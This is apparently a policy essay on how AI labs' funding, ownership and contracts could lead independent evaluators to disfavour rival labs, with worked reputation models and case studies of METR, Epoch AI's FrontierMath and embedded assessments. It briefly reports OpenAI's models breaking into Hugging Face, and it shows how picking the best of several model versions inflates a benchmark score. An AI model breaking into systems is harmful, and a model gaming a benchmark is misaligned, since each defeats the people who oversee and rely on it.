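Non-voting shares matter because an investor's share of the votes can differ from its share of the equity. Laster recounts that Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but had majority control because most of his shares carried ten votes each. A lab with non-voting shares could own a far larger stake in an evaluator without being able to elect any directors.

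Data barriers mainly reduce the risk that rivals will withdraw, since they make leaks to the investor less likely. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing the "clean team" used in company mergers, which sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. An evaluator could keep the people who test a rival's model separate from those who deal with the investor. It might want to do this even without an investor, since labs that share an auditor may worry about leaks.

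Epoch AI emphasises editorial independence as a safeguard. It publishes six questions that it considers when choosing partners, including whether the work will become public and whether Epoch AI will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. None of the six questions is about whether a partner's competitors can have the same service. Even so, in 2026 Epoch AI tested Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, the benchmark that Google DeepMind's rival OpenAI had commissioned and paid for. Epoch AI's list of projects doesn't show whether the test was on equal terms.

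None of these safeguards directly protects the decision that matters most to a rival, which is whom the evaluator accepts as a customer. An evaluator could protect it by promising to test any lab's models at published prices and to allot testing slots by a published rule. A rival could then complain about a specific breach instead of guessing at the managers' motives.

### Why neutrality is worth money

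A lab pays an outsider to test its model partly because people discount what the lab says about itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists "robust methodological independence" among the things outside assessment can add. If buyers and regulators come to see an evaluator as serving one lab, they will trust its approval little more than the lab's own. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise argues that auditors' reputations "rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments". However, it does not treat reputation as sufficient, and also recommends disclosure rules, limits on shareholdings and an outside body to oversee auditors.

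Accountants made this argument long before AI evaluators existed. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of Ernst & Young, defended firms that earned large consulting fees from companies they audited. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?*, he argued that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because "the reputation of their firm is too important".

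Firms that run benchmarks and rankings have a further reason to serve every developer, because their results are comparative. If a popular ranking left out Google's models, a lab that had invested in it could no longer use it to advertise having beaten them. Refusing a rival would therefore make the investor's own scores less useful, which would offset some of what the investor gained.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promises and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but if a firm cheats one buyer, all the others find out and nobody buys from it on trust again.

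Even so, the threat may fail if competition has pushed the price down until it only just covers the cost of good work, because a firm that cheats then has no future profit to lose. Every firm then cheats, and buyers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality. To keep firms honest, the price has to leave a continuing profit that is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium buyers pay to "protection money".

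An evaluator's neutrality is a quality of this kind, because a lab can't inspect it before signing a contract. Suppose that customers other than the rival bring the evaluator a profit of π a year because they believe it is neutral. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next year, which is lower if the owners are impatient or the evaluator might not survive. The future value of the neutral business is

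V = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

If π is $5 million and δ is 0.8, the first future year is worth $4 million today, the next $3.2 million, and so on, for a total of $20 million.

Let p be the probability that customers find out about a refusal, and assume that they all leave if they do. The expected loss of trust, P in the previous section, is then pV. A lab can profitably pay independent managers to refuse a rival only if its gain G exceeds L + pV, where L is the lost business from the rival. This means that the bargain pays only if

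p < (G − L)/V.

With the earlier figures of $12 million for G and $10 million for L, the limit is 2/20, or 10%. The earlier illustration put P at $20 million, its value when discovery is certain. The limit changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | V ($ million) | A refusal pays if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | Below 10% |
| Neutral business grows 10% a year | 33 | Below 6% |
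| δ is 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 5 | Below 40% |
| The lab gains $20 million instead of $12 million | 20 | Below 50% |
| The lab gains more than $30 million | 20 | Anything, even 100% |

Growth strengthens the reputation argument. Klein and Leffler found that firms need a smaller premium to stay honest when they expect demand to grow, and evaluators' revenues have been growing rapidly. But growth also attracts new entrants, and price competition could reduce evaluators' profits. A non-profit may have little profit to lose, but if donors give because they think it is neutral, the risk of losing future grants gives it the same reason to stay honest.

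A lower δ could describe an evaluator whose founders expect to sell it soon. Klein and Leffler show that reputation cannot keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will make its last sale. The firm would cheat on that sale, and buyers would expect this, so it would have no future business to protect at the second-to-last sale either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. An uncertain end date avoids the problem, so a start-up that might be sold one day still has reason to behave well. Founders who are already negotiating a sale to a lab have much less reason, unless the price depends on the evaluator keeping its other customers.

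Reputation also restrains people only to the extent that they would bear the loss. Independent managers have all of V to protect, while a lab that controls the firm with a small stake has only a small share of it. The reputation argument therefore depends on the lab not controlling the firm.

### Secrecy makes a refusal cheaper

A refusal damages an evaluator's reputation only if people hear about it and connect it with the funder. Suppose there is a 30% chance that other customers hear about it. If the lab's funding is public, they can make the connection, so p, the chance that both happen, is 30% and the expected loss of trust is $6 million. A refusal then costs $16 million in all, more than the lab's $12 million gain. If the funding is secret, with a 25% chance of becoming known, p falls to 7.5% and the expected loss to $1.5 million. The total cost is then $11.5 million, which is less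 than the lab's gain, so the bargain is profitable.

In this example, the lab's money and the evaluator's managers are the same in both cases, and only the secrecy differs. An evaluator that relies on its reputation to reassure rivals should therefore disclose who funds it. It may be reluctant to, because disclosure could drive away some customers immediately, while the gain in credibility comes later.

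Confidential contracts cause a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that labs and evaluators usually negotiate terms individually and in confidence, and that labs sometimes don't name the evaluator. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers have to know which firm produced what they bought. If they don't, poor work hurts the whole industry's reputation, and the firm responsible bears only part of the damage.

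A blunt refusal is hard to hide, because the refused lab knows it was turned away and has lawyers, a press office and contacts at other labs. But complaining may mean admitting that its model went without an outside test, and the evaluator can say it lacks staff. Lesser forms of favouritism are harder to detect. Suppose that delaying a rival's test costs the evaluator $1 million in business and is worth $3 million to the investing lab. If discovery would cost the full $20 million, the delay pays when p is below 10%, the same limit as for the refusal. But p is more likely to be that low for a delay, because a rival that cannot see the testing queue has little chance of proving that it was pushed back.

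### Tests need things that labs have

There is also a practical case for accepting developers' involvement. Good tests cost a lot, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for them as "unpredictable and insufficient". Labs have plenty of money and an immediate use for the results. Evaluators have few staff, and labs often want tests at short notice. One lab's money could therefore improve its rivals' access by paying for people and equipment that the evaluator uses for all labs.

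Labs also employ or have employed many of the people who know how to test frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many such experts hold shares in AI companies, and that excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors. It recommends that an audit's leader own no direct stake in the audited company, and that others be allowed to take part if they disclose theirs.

The models themselves are the hardest thing for an evaluator to get elsewhere. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access a lab grants shapes an evaluator's whole method. For example, estimating how dangerous a model could be may require a version without its safeguards, which the developer seldom gives to outsiders.

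All this is a good reason for labs to cooperate with evaluators, and perhaps to pay them, but a weaker reason to own stakes in them. A lab can give an evaluator access to its model under a testing contract, and its researchers can advise on a benchmark, without the lab holding shares. Equity mainly adds capital, which some evaluators can raise from venture funds. The practical argument for lab investment is therefore most persuasive for specialised work that would otherwise go unfunded.

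### What defenders have to show

Independent management and reputation can be enough only if people would notice an evaluator refusing to test a rival's model. In a public ranking they probably would, because anyone can see that a leading model is missing and ask why. They are much less likely to notice when an evaluator declines to run a confidential test before a model's release. MacLeod, who surveyed research on how people enforce incomplete contracts, found that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism is very sensitive to the kind of good or service. The same is likely true of evaluation, so an assurance that is credible from a public leaderboard may not be credible from a private testing firm.

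The reputation argument also requires that customers be able to leave. The calculations above assume that discovery costs the evaluator all its neutral business, but customers with no alternative might complain and stay. If half the business in the example could not go elsewhere, discovery would cost $10 million instead of $20 million, and the refusal would pay at any chance of discovery below 20%. This is a problem for the reputation argument because the evaluators that rivals would find hardest to replace, such as the few teams with expertise in biological weapons, are also the ones other customers would find hardest to leave.

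Finally, the future business an evaluator keeps by staying neutral has to be worth more to it than the funder's favour. That depends on how much of its income comes from elsewhere. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a common rule in other industries treats a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal parts from five frontier labs would get 20% from each, so it would exceed either limit even if it favoured none of them. Selling to banks, insurers and governments as well would reduce each lab's share and give the evaluator more customers with no stake in which lab wins.

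## The case for removing the financial tie

Even with non-voting shares, data barriers and editorial independence, a funded evaluator's managers still decide which labs to accept. Critics of labs' funding think that even honest managers find it hard to ignore who pays them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that financial interests can unintentionally influence which evidence experts pursue, and that organisational separation and professional credentials do not protect against this well enough. Their argument is about how evaluators judge models, but it applies equally to how evaluators choose customers. A manager with one free team and requests from two labs may sincerely believe that the funder's model is more urgent.

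An economic argument for removing the tie is that none of the usual safeguards stops a lab from offering an evaluator's independent managers a deal to disadvantage its rival. But a lab that has never paid the evaluator can't threaten to withdraw payments. Some reformers therefore want evaluators to refuse all money from labs. Others would limit how much an evaluator could take from any one lab, or have all the labs pay into a fund that someone else spends.

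### Disclosure and limits

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. Disclosure would make a lab's shares in an auditor public. The paper's rule that the leader of an audit should own no stake in the audited lab doesn't cover the lab's stake in the auditor. To reduce auditors' dependence on one client, the paper points to the fee limits used in other industries and calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

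It also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that labs can't shop around for a favourable auditor. These would make it harder for an auditor to charge its funder's rival more, but they apply only once the auditor has accepted the job, so an auditor could turn the rival away without breaking them.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, also relies on disclosure to deal with ownership. Disclosure lets the owner's competitor decide whether to go ahead with a test, but it leaves the evaluator just as dependent on its owner or any other large source of income. Because the duty to disclose comes from testing the competitor, an evaluator that refused the test would have no duty to disclose.

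### A fund that all labs pay into

Under either set of rules, labs could still choose and pay their own evaluators. In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed that an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit, select and pay the assessors instead. Each leading AI company would pay the fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fees of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Assessors who worked with a single AI company would have to rotate after a set period.

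Such a fund would greatly reduce assessors' dependence on one client. If five labs each paid in $10 million to $50 million, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million to spend, and no lab could promise an assessor its next job. The fund would also make refusals harder to hide. In the earlier calculations, refusing a rival was profitable only if other customers were unlikely to find out. An administrator who assigned an assessor to the rival's model would know immediately if the assessor declined, and could stop giving it work.

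Koivula and Tlaie had a different problem in mind, though. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from the company. They worry about assessors who own shares in AI companies, but a lab could pay into the fund and still own part of an assessor, offer it computing credits, or commission a benchmark from it outside the fund.

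A fund could even create a new way to shut out rivals. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the big developers set up, to recruit the fund's founding members and provide its first money. If the fund paid only for tests of its members' models, a new lab or a Chinese one might find the best assessors fully booked. Putting an independent non-profit in charge reduces this risk, but the fund would still need a rule on whether non-contributing labs can have their models tested.

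Kalkar and colleagues go further and would make payment compulsory. They are writing about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators licensed by a government or other official body. They object that voluntary funds depend on companies' goodwill, citing Meta's Oversight Board. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta to refill it. They prefer the American system for reviewing medicines, in which drug companies have had to pay fees towards the regulator's work since 1992.

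Under their plan, one body would license evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the labs' fees and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for each test. A committee would first check the bidders' expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among those that passed. When several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. Neither labs nor evaluators could help govern the administrator. Whatever they found, evaluators would be paid as they reached agreed milestones, so an evaluator that delayed testing its investor's rival would also delay its own payment.

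The plan's equity rules apply mainly to individuals. Evaluators who own shares in a lab, or whose close relatives do, could not take part in testing it. Kalkar and colleagues set no limit on a lab's stake in an evaluation firm, but the committee would consider conflicts of interest, and a lab could object to a firm over a documented conflict. A lab could therefore reject a firm that its competitor partly owned. That would protect the lab's secrets, but if no other firm had the right skills, the lab would have to accept the conflict or go without the test.

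Kalkar and colleagues address equal treatment of rivals in only one place, the terms of the fund's grants. The fund would give grants for shared testing methods and training, and the results would have to be "available on equal terms". This would prevent an evaluator from reserving a grant-funded method for one lab. It would not apply to a private benchmark that a lab had commissioned, which is the kind of input a funder is most likely to want for itself. The proposal would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the labs they test, so an evaluator that sells labs help with fixing their models might have to choose between that work and testing.

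### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the main experiment on changing who pays auditors, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years.

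One group of factories went on hiring auditors as before, while the other was randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool. Their fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent technicians then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

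The old system was corrupt. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups were also more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

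This is strong evidence that payment arrangements affect what auditors report. But the reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the central pool from that of the threat of a back-check. A fund for AI evaluators that copied only the pool might achieve less.

Back-checks would be fairly easy for a benchmark with a fixed scoring rule, because a second team could run the same questions on the same version of the model. They would be much harder for an open-ended investigation of whether a model deceives its users, since two competent teams might look in different places and neither could check its findings against a known correct answer. Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same standard measurements, but an administrator looking for experts in biological weapons might have two or three teams to choose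 from.

Random assignment is the part of the reform that matters most to rival developers, because an auditor who doesn't choose its customers can't favour one of them. But Duflo and colleagues measured whether auditors told the truth about factories, not whether they turned any away. Gujarat's factories were not competing for audits and had no reason to want an auditor to refuse their neighbours. The experiment supports pooled payment as a remedy for lenient scoring, but its effect on refusals has to be inferred from theory.

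### What American law requires so far

A regulator also backed the Gujarat reform. American states have begun to legislate on AI evaluators, and Congress is considering doing so, but most of the measures contain little about who may own or pay an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed eight of them as they stood in October 2026. The following six are the most relevant to evaluators' independence.

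| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators can seek a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need annual audits from 2028, by auditors "financially independent" of frontier companies |
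| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence requires independence from the AI industry, and the state can revoke it if that independence is compromised |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed evaluators would audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months |

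California has gone furthest in setting up licensing for evaluators, but it doesn't require any lab to use a licensed evaluator. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two Californian bills. OpenAI has also told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it supports the act's provision for licensed evaluators. The big labs evidently don't regard these measures as a threat to their current arrangements.

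Illinois has the strictest wording of the enacted laws, but its meaning is unclear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the requirement that each large developer "annually retain a third party" to carry out the audit. Developers normally pay the auditors they retain, so financial independence presumably doesn't rule out taking the developer's money. It could mean that no lab owns shares in the auditor, or that the auditor earns only a small part of its income from any one lab. These readings would have very different effects on an evaluator such as Vals AI, which names no lab among its investors but does business with several.

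The review by Kalkar and colleagues mentions no provision in any of the eight measures that requires an evaluator to accept every lab or offer them all the same terms. This is understandable, because legislators are worried about auditors who are too friendly to the labs they audit. But compulsory audits would make refusals more harmful. In Illinois from 2028, a lab that no qualified auditor would accept could not comply with the law, so it would lose much more than an endorsement. A licensing body could deal with this by making equal terms a condition of the licence.

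### METR, which takes no payment from labs

METR has tried the simplest remedy, refusing the money. Donations fund it, apart from a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also rejects donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is stricter than the one its founder, Beth Barnes, described in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which allowed some donations from labs' staff, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

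METR's $71 million in commitments over a recent six-month period shows that an evaluator can now raise a lot without labs' money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts that total to an annual rate of $142 million. That rate is probably too high, because donors often spread commitments over several years and METR may not keep raising money at that pace.

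METR still accepts free use of the labs' models. Barnes listed this among the organisation's remaining conflicts of interest, and said that several labs provide access for research even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. METR uses the free tokens for engineering as well as evaluations, so they subsidise some of its everyday software work, which it would have to pay for if a lab withdrew them. METR's funding page gives no estimate of what the tokens are worth.

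METR has a good record with rival labs. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how that company's models broke into Hugging Face. One would expect this from an evaluator with no funder to favour. But it is weak evidence that refusing payment made the difference, because Epoch AI accepts commissions from labs and has also worked with four competing labs.

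### The dispute over METR's donors

In September 2026, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed bringing outside evaluators into the company, Bass (2026), a Substack author, claimed in a post on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and they now make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass argues that the organisations that fund METR depend on this money, and that METR therefore can't risk harming Anthropic.

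Parts of the allegation are well supported. Protos did not check the whole allegation, but it cites Forbes reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake of at most 0.8% into a non-profit in early 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% is worth $7.7 billion. Moskovitz has confirmed that all the couple's Anthropic shares are in their foundation and says they bring "no personal benefit".

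It is less certain that the shares make up most of the portfolio. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic. If those assets were separate from the Anthropic shares and have kept their value, even the full 0.8% stake would be about 43% of the total.

The last step, from the foundation to METR, is the weakest. METR lists more than a dozen donors and funds as supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. It lists neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Moskovitz and Tuna back, although it also refers to "many others". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied to Bass that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter whom Protos quotes thought this missed the point, because Coefficient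 Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

METR's published policy is to take no money from Anthropic or its staff, which answers the charge about the payroll. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove. But the ban on donations covers labs' employees, not their investors, so Moskovitz could give to METR without breaking it. One of METR's named supporters is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. That link to Anthropic is more direct than any Bass describes. A rule that covered donors with large shareholdings in labs would close this gap, but it would exclude some of the people most willing to fund AI safety work.

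Even if Bass were right about the money, it would give METR's donors little reason to want rival labs shut out. If refusing to test a rival's model earned Anthropic $12 million, as in the earlier examples, a foundation with 0.8% of Anthropic would gain $96,000. Its gain would reach $8 million only if the refusal earned Anthropic $1 billion. By contrast, a damaging report on Anthropic that lowered the company's value by just 1% would cost the foundation about $77 million. Bass's objection is therefore much more serious as an argument about lenient assessments of Anthropic than about refusals to test OpenAI's or Google's models.

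It also applies more directly to Epoch AI, which does name Coefficient Giving as a funder. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that the foundation's latest general grant was more than two and a half times the $8.5 million it gave in April 2025, which makes this one donor very important to Epoch AI. Other industries limit the fees auditors can take from a client, but no equivalent limit exists for what evaluators can take from a donor.

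### What an evaluator gives up

An evaluator that refuses labs' money will usually have a smaller budget, and few can expect to raise as much as METR. But Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. This matters for rival developers because an evaluator with too few staff has to turn work away, whoever funds it.

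METR's work at Anthropic is an example. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks there testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. By October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. More than a tenth of METR's full-time staff may therefore be occupied with one lab. If another lab asked for the same service and METR had nobody to send, that lab would be at a disadvantage even though no money had changed hands.

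METR refuses payment and has so far kept its access. Anthropic gives METR the highest of its three planned levels of access and cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, although it can require narrow redactions. Faculty, whose work Anthropic pays for, has more limited access and publication rights for now, as does the non-profit SecureBio. But the labs still choose their evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, Reuters reports. That choice gives a lab leverage even over an evaluator that won't take its money. An evaluator that had spent months learning one company's systems would have a lot to lose if the company ended the arrangement.

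Only a legal right to access would end the evaluator's dependence on the lab's goodwill. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluator would set out what it needed to see, the licensing body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the lab objected. The process might be slow, and leading labs release new models about every two months. To ask for bids, appoint an evaluator and hear the lab's objections before each release, an administrator would need to have settled most of the terms in advance. Most of the institutions in the plan also don't exist yet.

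## Can a contract restrict rivals when the evaluator runs itself?

An evaluator that accepts no investment from labs can still sign a contract that limits its freedom. Its managers usually get something in return, such as money to build a benchmark or rare access to the inside of a lab. They can't change their minds after signing, so the contract also provides the commitment needed for a lasting refusal to work with rivals.

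Two sets of agreements show how OpenAI's contracts with evaluators in which it owns no stake can affect its rivals. In 2024 OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from Epoch AI, and in November 2026 it agreed to let four evaluators work inside the company.

### OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath

Epoch AI wanted mathematics problems hard enough to test the best models, and it needed a lot of money to commission them from experts. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

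OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It is entitled to the questions and solutions for 250 of them, but only to the questions for the other 50, which form a held-out set. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else, and it needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

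Epoch AI asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath. The 20 December version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledges OpenAI's support, but Epoch AI did not explain then that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the answers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticised the arrangement in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contract was only partly to blame for the secrecy, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that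 an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start.

Epoch AI apologized for how it had handled disclosure. It described OpenAI's ownership of the problems as typical of commissioned work and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. A researcher at OpenAI said separately that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o3. That may well be true, but the arrangement protected OpenAI much better than it protected anyone else. OpenAI could enforce the ban on sharing under its contract, while its rivals' protection against an unfair comparison was a verbal promise they were not party to.

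The held-out set was also less of a safeguard than it seemed, because OpenAI announced o3's record before Epoch AI had finished the set. Epoch AI said in its reply on LessWrong that the set let it verify models' abilities independently. But in *bruce's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user bruce pointed out that the set did not exist yet, citing a post by Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer. In its own clarification, Epoch AI wrote that it was still "finalizing" the 50 problems.

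### What rivals lost and what they kept

Epoch AI could still test rivals' models, such as Google's or Anthropic's, on FrontierMath and publish the scores without OpenAI's approval. A rival whose model outscored OpenAI's could advertise the result.

An outright refusal to evaluate a lab's model mainly deprives the lab of an endorsement. Under FrontierMath's terms, rivals could still get the endorsement but not the questions and solutions, which are useful for developing models. A lab that has them can run the benchmark whenever it likes, see which kinds of problem its model gets wrong, and check whether a change has helped. A lab without them has to wait for Epoch AI's result and can't read the questions its model failed.

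A promise not to train on the problems doesn't remove this advantage. Suppose a lab has ten versions of a model that would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On a set of 250, each version's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If the lab tests all ten and releases the one with the highest score, that version will score about 29% on average, a gain of about four points without any training on the problems. The real gain would probably be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems, so their scores vary together.

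The held-out set could reveal cruder abuses. A model that had memorised the answers to the 250 problems might solve 60% of them but only 25% of the other 50. The set could not reveal the four-point gain in the example, however, because with only 50 held-out problems the two scores have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Epoch AI could allow for a difference in difficulty by comparing OpenAI's results with a rival's on both sets, though the rival's scores would add some noise.

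OpenAI also has the held-out questions, so it could try to work out the answers itself. Its rivals may be able to do the same, because an evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers has to send the questions there, and the developer could in principle record them. The difference in access to the questions is therefore smaller than it appears from the contract, but OpenAI is still the only lab entitled to 250 worked solutions.

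Whether this amounts to foreclosure depends on what would have happened without the contract. If nobody else would have paid for 300 problems, rivals are better off because they can take part in a demanding public test. If another funder would have paid without asking for the answers, OpenAI's terms made rivals worse off. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders but doesn't say what the others offered.

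Epoch AI's account does not mention any rival asking for the problems, so FrontierMath is an example of a contractual restriction with no known refusal. A refusal might never occur, because a rival would need OpenAI's permission and would expect a no, so it might not ask.

The contract also made the restriction harder to notice, because Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's funding without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI consented within weeks, but a lab could use the same kind of clause to hide an exclusive arrangement for longer.

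### FrontierMath since the dispute

The restriction remained after the controversy. OpenAI commissioned harder problems to expand the benchmark, and by January 2026 the research publisher Our World in Data was describing FrontierMath as 350 problems and noting that OpenAI had exclusive access to some of them. That description accompanies the scores, so readers comparing models can at least learn that one of the competitors has seen part of the test.

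OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI restricted one product but didn't make Epoch AI an exclusive supplier. Epoch AI went on selling its services to Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, competitors that couldn't have that product.

Those competitors could commission their own problems on the same terms. This would be fairer to the largest labs, because each would have a private set to develop with, but it wouldn't help a small lab that couldn't afford one. If Epoch AI combined the sets, public comparisons would also be harder to interpret, because each sponsor would have seen the answers to a different part of the test.

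### Why labs want to keep evaluators apart

Epoch AI could make FrontierMath in its own offices. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside a lab, where they may see its unreleased models, training methods and code. The lab therefore has more reason to worry about what those staff will do for its competitors.

Labs began to offer this kind of access after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident from inside OpenAI. They planned a two-day visit but spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that listed independent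 evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not specify how it should work.

Labs and evaluators then had to negotiate the details. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October, describes these private talks, citing people who knew about them. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

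The second proposal would directly restrict an evaluator's work for rivals, even though the lab owned no shares in the evaluator. Its effect depends on whether "evaluators" means individual people or whole organisations. Suppose an evaluation firm has 30 qualified staff and sends six of them to one lab for four months. Over a year, the firm has 360 staff-months of work to sell. The following table also shows what would happen if the lab added a six-month cooling-off period, during which the evaluators could not work at another lab.

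| Restriction | Staff-months closed to rivals | Share of the year's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The six people can't work at two labs at once | 24 | 7% |
| The same, plus six months' cooling-off for those six | 60 | 17% |
| Nobody from the organisation can work at another lab during the assessment | 120 | 33% |
| The same, plus six months' cooling-off for everyone | 300 | 83% |

A ban that applied only to the six people would hardly affect rivals, because those people would be busy anyway. A ban on the whole organisation would also keep rivals from working with another 24 people who had never entered the lab or seen its secrets. Labs release new models about every two months, so a rival could go through two releases before anyone at the organisation was available, or five if there were also a cooling-off period. Rivals might still be able to buy ordinary tests from the organisation if the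 ban covered only embedded work.

METR's recent work suggests that labs did not insist on barring it, as an organisation, from working with rivals. It had six employees at Anthropic in October and agreed in November to carry out assessments at OpenAI. Unless it had left Anthropic by then, it was dealing with both labs at once. Different people could still have done the work at each lab, so this doesn't rule out a ban on individuals working at both.

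Several labs could also impose such bans without meaning to weaken anyone. If OpenAI bound each of its four assessors as a whole organisation, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could not bring any of them in until the work finished. In a field with few specialists, the first lab to sign would get the best teams, leaving its competitors to choose from the rest. An evaluator would also lose less trust by accepting such a ban than by turning a rival away as a favour, because it could point to a reasonable concern about trade secrets. An exclusive contract would therefore be easier to obtain than the refusals considered earlier.

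### The terms for OpenAI's four assessors

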